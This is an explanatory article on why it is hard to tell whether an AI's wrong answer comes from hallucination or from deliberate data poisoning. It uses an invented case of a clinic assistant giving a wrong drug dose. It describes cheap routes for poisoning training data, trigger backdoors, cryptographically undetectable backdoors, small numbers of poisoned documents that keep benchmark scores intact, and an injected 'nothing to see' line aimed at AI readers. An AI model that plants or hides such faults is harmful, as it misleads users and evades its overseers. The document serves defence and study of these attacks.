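# Data poisoning or hallucination: why the cause of an AI system's wrong answer is hard to establish

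## What poisoning, hallucination and other causes of wrong answers are

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it is the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Sometimes the text is false. Someone may have planted the falsehood, either in the text the model learned from or in a document the system fetched while answering, which security researchers call poisoning. People tend to call false answers hallucinations, which suggests that the model produced the error on its own and nobody is to blame. The cause of a wrong answer is hard to establish because poisoning and hallucination can look identical to a user, since both produce a fluent sentence with a wrong fact in it, and using the terms loosely adds to the difficulty.

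### How a language model gets its information

A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, mostly from the web, and a training program gradually adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Most of what a model can later tell a user about medicine or history comes from this stage, but the weights do not record which page a fact came from.

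The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a typical sequence. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model that scores answers. Finally, the developer adjusts the first model towards answers that score well. A company that licenses or downloads the finished model may fine-tune it again on its own data.

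The model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers a question. It produces the answer from those weights and from its context, which is the text it is given at the time. The context contains the user's question and usually a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the application's developer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program also finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the context, so the operator can update the system's information without retraining the model. Some assistants also have a memory, which consists of notes from earlier sessions that the software inserts into later ones.

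False data can enter at every one of these points. Pretraining is exposed because anyone can publish on the web. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, describes two cheap methods. Some datasets are lists of web addresses whose content stays on the original sites, so a person who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users of the dataset download from it. Buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset as little as $60. The second method uses the snapshots of its pages that Wikipedia publishes twice a month at known times. If an attacker edits a page just before the snapshot, the false text goes into the published copy even if volunteers later correct the live page. According to one analysis, an attacker could alter as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

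Fine-tuning uses less data, but the data often comes from many contributors, any of whom may submit bad examples. Anyone who can edit a page or folder that the search program covers can change what the system retrieves. Memory can carry a falsehood from one session to the next. In early 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document could write false entries into the long-term memory of Google's Gemini.

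### Poisoning, pollution and injected instructions

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data that a model learns from, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. In the simplest form, the attacker repeats a false claim in many places. Mirjalili (2025), in *What is AI poisoning?*, imagines someone who creates many web pages stating as fact that eating lettuce cures cancer. A model trained on those pages may repeat the claim to anyone who asks about cancer treatment.

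A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase or some other pattern. In Mirjalili's example, the attacker adds a few items to the training data that look normal except for the nonsense word "alimir123". The model then answers normally when asked for an opinion of a public figure, but produces an insult when the same question ends with the nonsense word. A tester would discover the lettuce claim by asking about lettuce and cancer, but a tester who does not know the trigger could question the backdoored model for a very long time without finding the planted behaviour.

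Retrieval poisoning means planting false documents where a system will fetch them. The model's weights do not change, so a planted document can affect an answer only if it is still in place and the search program retrieves it for that question. Retrieval poisoning is easiest in a data void, a topic with so few reliable sources that unreliable ones dominate search results.

In prompt injection, by contrast, the planted text works as an instruction. This is possible because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. A user can type the rogue instruction directly, or an outsider can hide it in an email or web page that the system later reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. Planting a page that gives a false drug dose is retrieval poisoning, while planting one that tells the system to ignore its other sources is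 indirect prompt injection. An attacker can do both with a single page.

All of these are deliberate acts, but a great deal of false or low-quality data reaches models without anyone intending to mislead them. This is called data pollution. "The difference between pollution and poisoning is simply intent," says Gary McGraw, founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, in CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026). Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, sees pollution as the main problem in companies today, which load outdated manuals, old drafts and conflicting databases into their assistants and expect reliable answers. Models add to this pollution when their errors end up on the web and later models train on them. McGraw calls this recursive pollution, and his institute's analysis of 81 risks of language models ranks it first, as Duo reported.

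McGraw's distinction is the right one, but it is hard to apply. An honest misprint and a malicious one can be the same string of characters, and training on either then produces the same model. Evidence that a false text was poison and not pollution therefore has to come mostly from outside the model, such as who wrote the page, when they wrote it, what else they published and what they stood to gain.

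Not everyone keeps to these meanings, so any count of poisoning cases depends heavily on the definition used. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "data poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary controls part of the training data, and they class documents planted for a system to read at answer time separately, as "resource control". Chris Cochran, also of SANS, prefers the broader term "context poisoning", which covers any place where a model takes in information, including retrieval, memory and exchanges between AI agents. The CSO Online article says that most companies are already poisoning their own systems with stale files, but shortly afterwards it quotes McGraw's definition, which excludes such cases. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told the outlet that his firm had caught data poisoning in the wild, and gave the example of a malicious script containing a line that assured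 any AI reading it that there was nothing to see. No model had learned from that line, so under the stricter definition it was an indirect prompt injection.

### What "hallucination" covers

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces. The word describes the output and does not identify its cause. This is the most useful definition, but many others are in use. A 2024 survey of fourteen bibliographic databases by Maleki and colleagues, cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), found no consistent usage. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

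The word "hallucination" is confusing partly because its meaning has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true, and it later came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong. All three senses are still in use. For example, a model might be given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, reply that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher who studies general factual questions might not. The paper proposes that anyone judging an answer should first state what counts as the truth, what part of it the model could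 see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. A hallucination is then any claim that is false by that standard, regardless of what caused it.

For anyone who suspects poisoning, the most important disagreement is over whether a model hallucinates when it accurately repeats a false statement from its training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures hallucination against the training data and the input, and treats correctness about the world as a separate matter. One example is a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which, asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, names Tokyo. The answer is out of date but agrees with the training data, so it does not count as a hallucination. By the same rule, a model that accurately repeats a falsehood planted in its training data is not hallucinating.

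*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as any generated fact that conflicts with established knowledge or with the supplied context, so it would count a planted falsehood that a model repeats. The paper sorts these errors by likely origin. In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the training data and the model still got it wrong. In a Type B error, the training data contained an incorrect fact, or a fact that the model took out of context. In a Type C error, the training data contained neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one. A repeated planted falsehood is Type B, and so is a repeated misprint, because the scheme does not take into account who wrote the text or why.

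Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, takes an even broader view of hallucination and lists poisoned retrieval among the weaknesses that lead to it. Shao opens with Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 presented as fact an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers. Whoever wrote the joke knew it was false but presumably did not intend to mislead a search engine. By the definitions above, the story was pollution that arrived through retrieval, and the answer was also a hallucination.

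An answer can be both a hallucination and the result of poisoning, because "hallucination" describes a kind of output and "poisoning" describes a cause. The question "hallucination or poisoning?" is therefore badly formed. If an attacker tries to spread a believable falsehood and succeeds, the system will produce the kind of statement that people call a hallucination. The alternatives to poisoning are other causes: a guess where there was little training data (ordinary statistical error is enough to produce such guesses), an honest mistake in a source, a misreading of a correct document, or a bad instruction.

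More refined labels for wrong answers still don't identify their cause. Kim and colleagues classify confident errors by rephrasing the question. They call an error a "semantic illusion" if some rephrasing produces the right answer, and a "confabulation" if none does, in which case the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach. In a poisoned model, a planted falsehood that training had fixed firmly would survive every rephrasing, so the test would label it a confabulation. A backdoor would seem to disappear as soon as a rephrasing dropped the trigger, so the test would label the error a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues designed the test to help choose a remedy, not to identify the cause, and it may serve that purpose well.

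### Four questions about a wrong answer

An investigation goes more smoothly if it keeps four questions apart.

- **Is the output wrong?** This needs a trustworthy reference and someone competent to read it, but no access to the model.
- **By what route did the error arise?** It may have come from the weights or from something in the context. Triage belongs here: deciding whether poisoning caused a given wrong output at all, before looking for the poisoned data.
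- **Which data caused it?** This is source attribution. Finding a matching sentence in the training data does not settle it, since the model might have made the same error without that sentence.
- **Who put the data there, and why?** This is actor attribution, and it usually calls for records about people and accounts.

Answering one of these four questions does not answer the others. An investigator can prove a statement false without learning how it arose, or find the document responsible without learning whether its author lied or made a mistake. Poisoning is intentional by definition, so confirming a case requires some answer to all four questions, though an investigator who catches the attacker in the act may answer them all at once.

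### An invented case: the clinic's wrong dose

A hypothetical clinic gives its staff an AI assistant. The model comes from a commercial developer, a search program fetches passages from the clinic's prescribing guidelines, and an IT contractor wrote the system prompt. A nurse asks for the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. The correct answer is 5 mg, but the assistant answers 50 mg in its normal tone.

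| Possible cause | Traces it would leave | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|
| The model guessed | No source for the 50 mg figure in the context or the training data; the answer may change when someone asks again | Anyone can ask again; only the developer can search all the training data |
| An honest error in the training text | The wrong dose in the training data, perhaps on a page that its owner later corrected | The developer, if it kept the data; the public, if the page is still online |
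| A planted training text | The wrong dose in the training data, perhaps on many similar pages or beside an odd trigger phrase | The developer for the text; website hosts and domain registrars for who put it up |
| A planted document in the guidelines folder | The passage in the retrieval log, and a record of who uploaded or edited it | The clinic, if its system keeps such logs |
| A changed system instruction | A difference between the current prompt and earlier versions, and a record of who logged in | The clinic or its contractor, but not the nurse |

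The clinic would sensibly begin with the context, which is easy to check. Staff can read the passages that the search program fetched for the nurse's question. If one contains the 50 mg figure, they can remove it and ask again. If the answer returns to 5 mg, they have good evidence that the wrong figure came through the context from that document. They can also restore an earlier version of the system prompt and see whether the answer changes. The log may instead show that the model received the correct figure and still gave the wrong one, which suggests a misreading. Even when staff know how the error arose, they may not know whether anyone intended it, because a tired pharmacist can upload a misprint and a contractor can write a clumsy instruction.

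If the context is clean, the error probably came from the weights, and the clinic can do little to narrow down the cause further. The nurse would see the same sentence whether the model guessed, learned an honest error from its training text or learned from a planted text. Most developers do not publish their training data, so only they can search all of it. Ravichander and colleagues faced this problem when they traced software packages that eight models had invented. Only one of the eight, OLMo, had publicly disclosed training data, so for the others they searched public collections of web text as stand-ins. Even a developer with full access might find the 50 mg figure on an old forum page and be unable to tell whether the person who posted it had made a typing error.

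A backdoor would make the cause harder to establish. Suppose the attacker had tied the false dose to the drug's brand name, and the nurse used that name. A colleague who checks the assistant the next morning using the generic name gets the correct dose, 5 mg. The clinic would reasonably attribute the error to a random glitch and stop investigating.

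## Theory: why ordinary models err and why a planted fault can stay hidden

The clinic's staff could not tell from the answer whether the dose was guessed or planted. Two lines of theory help explain why. One shows that a model will make confident errors even if nobody has tampered with it, and the other that a dishonest trainer can hide a fault so well that no feasible inspection would find it.

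### Why a clean model makes false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in the right season. This kind of error can happen without anyone planting a fault, and the paper gives a mathematical reason.

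The proof connects writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Half the statements to be sorted are true ones from the training text, and half are plausible false ones picked at random. A language model can be used to sort them because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is classed as valid if its probability is above a threshold, one divided by the number of plausible false statements, and as invalid otherwise.

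Sorting mistakes then turn into writing mistakes. Suppose the sorter accepts a tenth of the false statements. Each has a probability above the threshold, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes. Now suppose it rejects some true statements. If the model is well calibrated, the rejected group as a whole still gets about as much probability as it has in the training text. Only a little of that can sit on true statements, because there are so few of them compared with false ones, and the rest goes to falsehoods. Adding the two effects gives the bound:

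error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting mistake rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The middle term is small when a question has many wrong answers, such as the 364 wrong dates for someone's birthday. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could predict text better by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

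Some models are not subject to the bound. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites an error-free training set. But these models don't reproduce the general pattern of language, which is what pretraining is for.

### Facts that appear only once

Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest when a fact follows no rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year the novel *The Shining* was published. No rule makes it 1977, so a model can learn the date only by seeing it in its training data, whereas it could work out an unfamiliar sum from the rules of arithmetic.

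For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how much a model has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are from species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Similarly, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once (the singleton rate) is an estimate of how often users will ask about something the model never saw. The errors come mainly from those unseen facts, whose number is estimated from the facts seen once.

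With N training examples, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (fewest wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

If 20 million of 100 million training examples about birthdays concern a person who appears only once, the singleton rate is 20%. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points, and the third subtracts about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. The paper also proves that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% here, so the bound is close to the best possible. With the same singleton rate but less data, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 7.7% at one million examples and disappears at 10,000.

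The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each question has one correct answer unrelated to the answers to other questions, that there is only one way to write that answer, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. Real data break all these assumptions. The paper predicts that this raises error rates in most cases, but does not prove it in general.

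An earlier version of the bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, left out prompts and the option of declining to answer. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version guarantees nothing once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. The 2025 bound also has a limitation, which affects the clinic. If only ten doses of a drug are plausible, nine are wrong, and the second term subtracts 22 percentage points, more than the whole singleton rate in the example. Doses are also not purely arbitrary, since similar drugs often have similar doses. The general reasoning still applies to the nurse's question, but the 18% figure does not.

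### Why the guessing survives later training

These bounds apply to base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, contrary to a common claim. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Fine-tuning could in principle move a language model toward this behavior, and it does reduce some errors.

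"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also argues that the way developers test models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with no idea of someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Retrieval does not remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing useful.

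*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in a test's instructions. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, with one point for a correct answer, nine points off for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. Guessing a stranger's birthday would then lose almost nine points on average. The paper shows mathematically that guessing maximises the score under the usual grading, but it does not measure how much of the hallucination in any particular product comes from developers chasing scores.

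### What a wrong answer on a rare fact proves

A wrong answer is good evidence of poisoning only if it would be much less likely without poisoning. A clean model is likely to make confident errors about rare facts anyway, so the nurse's 50 mg answer is weak evidence of an attack if the drug is obscure. It would be somewhat stronger evidence if the drug were very common, because large models seldom get frequently repeated facts wrong.

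Even then, the training text might contain a popular mistake. Kalai and colleagues list copied errors ("garbage in, garbage out") among the causes of false output. They do not analyze this cause formally, because they think it obvious that a model trained on errors may repeat them, and they note that later training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They do not separate honest errors from planted ones, and one of the three studies they cite for copied errors is a data-poisoning experiment on medical models.

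Attackers also have a reason to choose rare topics, since many are data voids. Planted falsehoods and ordinary guesses may therefore appear in answers to the same kinds of question. The theory provides no way to tell them apart, but it gives a reason to examine the model's uncertainty, which several experiments have tried.

### A backdoor that inspection cannot find

The second line of theory concerns backdoors planted by a more powerful attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor and sells customers a service that changes a few digits of their application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the program always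 approves the loan. Random spot checks would almost never include such an altered application.

The paper defines "undetectable" by comparing an ordinary training procedure with one that produces a backdoored model and a secret key. Whoever holds the key can flip the model's decision on any input by altering the input slightly. An inspector is given a model from one of the two procedures. The backdoor is undetectable if no inspector working in polynomial time (roughly, any amount of computing practical for a large model) can tell which procedure produced the model noticeably better than chance.

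How strong this is depends on what the inspector is allowed to see. The paper gives one construction for a black-box inspector, who can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and another for a white-box inspector, who also receives the complete model, including every weight.

The black-box construction works on any model. It relies on digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key mark a message so that anyone can check the mark but nobody else can forge it. The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker that runs alongside the model. If part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the checker sets the output instead of the model. Finding even one triggering input without the key would require forging a signature, and someone who collects examples of such inputs still cannot make a new one. But a white-box inspector might notice the checker, which the trainer makes no effort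 to hide.

The white-box construction is harder to achieve and applies only to particular kinds of model. It uses a simple network with one hidden layer. The training procedure picks the first layer of weights at random and never changes them. The dishonest trainer follows this procedure exactly, using the client's data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The substituted numbers follow a regular pattern along one secret direction, and adding that direction to an input flips the decision. Because they look like ordinary random numbers, an inspector with all the weights and training data would still find nothing wrong.

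### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

These results assume that the underlying problems are hard, which nobody has proved. AI systems made several discoveries in cryptography and complexity theory during 2026, so these assumptions need checking again.

The signature backdoor needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. A dishonest trainer can use any secure signature scheme, and breaking one scheme does not show that one-way functions do not exist. In July 2026 Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack that significantly weakens one scheme, HAWK. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but they have withheld the details. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, the newer post-quantum standards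 do not share these weaknesses.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not show that either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the refutation gives subexponential algorithms for the logic problem 3-SAT and many related problems. A subexponential algorithm can still be far slower than a polynomial-time one, and undetectability is defined in terms of polynomial-time inspectors.

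The main white-box construction relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding short distances in such a grid appears to be very hard. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, one of which contains a new quantum attack. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that the attack works on certain structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient, and that Anthropic found no new attack on unstructured ones. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. The backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on the hardness of problems on arbitrary, unstructured lattices, and that assumption looks, if anything, slightly safer than before.

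A second white-box construction, for another simple kind of network, relies on the planted clique problem. In this problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people are friends, and then someone secretly makes everyone in one small group friends with each other. The task is to detect the change. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) reports that no polynomial-time method is known when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) builds new encryption on the same conjecture. So as of early December 2026, no published result had overturned any of the assumptions behind the undetectable backdoors.

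### A dishonest trainer has more power than someone who can only add data

The trainer in these proofs chooses the model's random numbers or edits the finished model. Someone who posts web pages in the hope that a developer will collect them can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would fail their white-box test, because such data tend to leave statistical traces in the model.

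*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot use poisoning to plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for a defender to learn from the same number of labelled examples. The attacker gives the model examples of inputs that should and should not set off the backdoor, and the model has to learn the rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule.

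Kaneko tested this on four language models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the backdoor was meant to respond when the number in a single secret position was large. After training on 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models followed this rule on new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other test, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attackers' models memorised most of their training examples, but neither group's models did better than chance on new inputs.

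This helps defenders only if they can get the examples. Kaneko assumes that the defender has the model's weights and a representative set of inputs already labelled as triggers or not. In a further test, the defender used an existing tool to search the model for likely triggers. This worked about as well as having the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two phrases, but when the trigger required ten phrases together, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The proof also leaves out attackers who craft the poisoned text itself around a secret key. It concerns working out a backdoor's rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists. The clinic would have neither the weights nor the examples, only one strange answer about a blood-pressure drug.

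### What remains open for real models and ordinary attackers

The white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed, whereas large language models have many layers and training changes all of their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training, though they show that the signature backdoor can. Kaneko also cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A dishonest supplier of language models is therefore a realistic worry, even though nobody has proved the full white-box result for such models.

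The proofs also describe an inspector who examines a model before anything has gone wrong. An investigator may be better placed after an incident, because the input that caused it may still be in a log, and running that input again could reproduce the fault. With the white-box backdoor, the key is the alteration made to the input, so comparing one altered input with its original would reveal it.

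Many poisoning attacks, such as the false claim about lettuce and cancer, have no trigger for cryptography to hide. None of these theorems addresses the practical questions of how many false documents it takes to plant such a claim and whether the model still passes its usual tests afterwards.

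## Experiments that poison a model on purpose

Researchers have studied both questions by training models on data they poisoned themselves. They usually also train a matching model on clean data, so they can see what the poison changed. Someone investigating a real incident almost never has that comparison. The experiments show fairly consistently that a poisoned model can keep its normal test scores, but their results vary much more on how much poison an attacker needs.

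### Why ordinary tests miss a narrow fault

Developers usually test a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A medical benchmark covers the whole of medicine, whereas a planted falsehood may concern a single drug. Suppose the poisoned topic makes up a share s of all the questions in a field, and a tester draws n questions from that field at random. Each question misses the topic with probability 1 − s, so the chance that at least one of them touches it is:

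1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested deliberately poisoned models on five sets of medical questions. If one medical question in 10,000 is about the drug targeted by the poisoning, then MedQA, a set of 1,273 licensing exam questions, has about a 12% chance of including one. All five sets together contain 6,493 questions, which raises the chance to about 48%. A tester would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance.

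Even then, the tester might not notice the fault. One extra wrong answer among 6,493 lowers the score by only 0.015 percentage points, and clean models get some questions wrong too. The calculation also treats benchmark questions as a random sample, but examiners prefer some topics to others, so they may ask often about a widely prescribed drug and never about an obscure one.

For a backdoor, s is the share of test questions that contain the trigger, which is zero for a nonsense word such as "alimir123".

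### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

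For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 420,000 out of 260 billion. Earlier researchers had usually expressed the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model of this size. If success depends on the number of documents rather than the percentage, a larger training set gives much less protection than people had assumed.

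The team found the same pattern with two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German, and the other made fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. In the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned without poison.

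The figure of 250 comes from an experiment that made models produce gibberish, which is much easier to notice than a plausible false fact. A user who sees a screen of random characters knows that something has broken and may report it, but the nurse who reads "50 mg" has no such warning. Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion parameters, try to plant believable falsehoods, or check whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into a commercial chatbot. Their result therefore does not show that 250 web pages could make a leading chatbot give the wrong dose.

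### False medical articles in a training set

The experiment by Alber and colleagues is closer to the clinic's problem, because it used believable falsehoods and no trigger. The team took The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, and first sorted its parts by how easily an outsider could add false material. Open web pages and question-and-answer sites were vulnerable, while collections such as PubMed, the US database of medical research, were not. Most of the medical terms in The Pile came from PubMed, but a significant number came from open web pages.

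The team then used a commercial chatbot model to write 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100. During training, they replaced a small share of the normal text with these articles. Human reviewers read hundreds of passages written by the poisoned and clean models and judged whether each one could harm a patient. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the smallest share that significantly raised the rate of harmful answers was 0.001%, in a model with 4 billion parameters.

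That model trained on about 105 billion tokens, so 0.001% is roughly a million tokens, or 1,750 articles of average length. Writing them would cost less than $4 at the team's rates. Getting them into a real training set would be harder. The team put the articles in directly, so the experiment does not show how many would get through a developer's data collection and filtering.

The poisoned models matched the clean ones on the usual benchmarks. One likely reason is that the benchmarks have narrow coverage. Another may be that the medical benchmarks are multiple choice, whereas the reviewers read passages the models wrote freely. A model might pick the right option and still write a dangerous paragraph about the same treatment.

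The team also tried three common remedies: telling the model to follow the best medical evidence, giving it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful answers. The models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions or use retrieved documents, so the first two remedies might work better on a modern chatbot. A summary by NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the study, describes the attack as aimed at models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the team poisoned only models it had trained itself.

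### A fact-check that ignores the cause

Alber and colleagues had more success with a check on the model's output. It uses their knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 facts in a form such as "this drug may treat that disease". GPT-4 breaks a passage into statements of the same form, and a program looks each one up in the graph. If any statement has no match, the program treats the passage as potentially harmful.

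The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). These figures make it look somewhat better than it is. Together with its overall accuracy of 78.1%, they imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only one passage in 100 were harmful, as might be true of a working assistant, fewer than two flags in 100 would be correct.

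The check also cannot show where an error came from. It compares the passage with the graph and does not use the training data, so it would flag the 50 mg dose whether the model had guessed it, copied a misprint or learned it from a planted article. Catching errors regardless of their cause helps protect patients, and NYU Langone suggests using the check against hallucinations as well.

A model that states a false medical fact but scores normally on benchmarks may not have been trained on poisoned data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false biomedical facts by directly editing 1.1% of a model's weights, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. An investigator would find no planted articles in its training data, because the attack changed only the weights.

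### What a planted fact does to a model's answers

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, looked at whether planted falsehoods make a model unsure of its answer or change that answer. They trained four small models further on texts about 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest. Some of the texts gave a plausible wrong answer, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah.

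When 10% of the texts were false, the models preferred the planted answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the texts were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The share of unclear answers hardly changed. The poison mostly replaced correct answers with the planted ones, so a tester looking for signs of confusion would have seen few.

These percentages do not apply to web data, because the extra training text consisted entirely of statements about the test facts. The training also harmed the models' general abilities, although the paper's summary says that overall performance held up. Scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, fell sharply, and much further than after similar training on true statements. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, stayed largely stable.

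Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used a stricter comparison in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching models on the true versions. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct tests.

They then tested versions of one model on a general-knowledge benchmark of 14,042 questions. The poisoned version scored 4.39 percentage points below the original model, but the version trained on true statements had fallen almost as far, and the remaining gap of 0.31 points could be due to chance. Nearly all of the decline came from the extra training itself, so a drop like this is not a reliable sign of tampering.

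Asking a model directly about the planted fact does not reliably reveal the fact's effects. Tian and Rizoiu also had the models answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and a fixed program used the answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained models. Some models given a smaller dose of poison showed the opposite mismatch. They still preferred the true capital when tested directly, but their yes-or-no answers led the program to the false one more often than before.

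Their other experiment used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

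Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, none of which appeared in the posts. An investigator who searched the training data for "13 people arrested for arson" would find no source and might reasonably conclude that the model had made the claim up. That would be only partly right, because the number was a kind of guess but the story around it came from the misinformation.

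### Whether later training removes the fault

The evidence is mixed on whether enough clean data in later training can remove the effects of poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. But Tian and Rizoiu found that after more training on text that left out the affected countries, the number of answers naming the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

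Training on the correct capitals restored the direct answers. In one set of runs, the corrected models preferred the true capital at least 96.4% of the time, but the program that relied on their yes-or-no answers picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. With models that had received the same correction but had never been poisoned, the program was right 88.4% of the time. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. These results come from a few runs of a single small model, but they suggest that a developer should not declare a fault repaired just because the model now answers the original question correctly.

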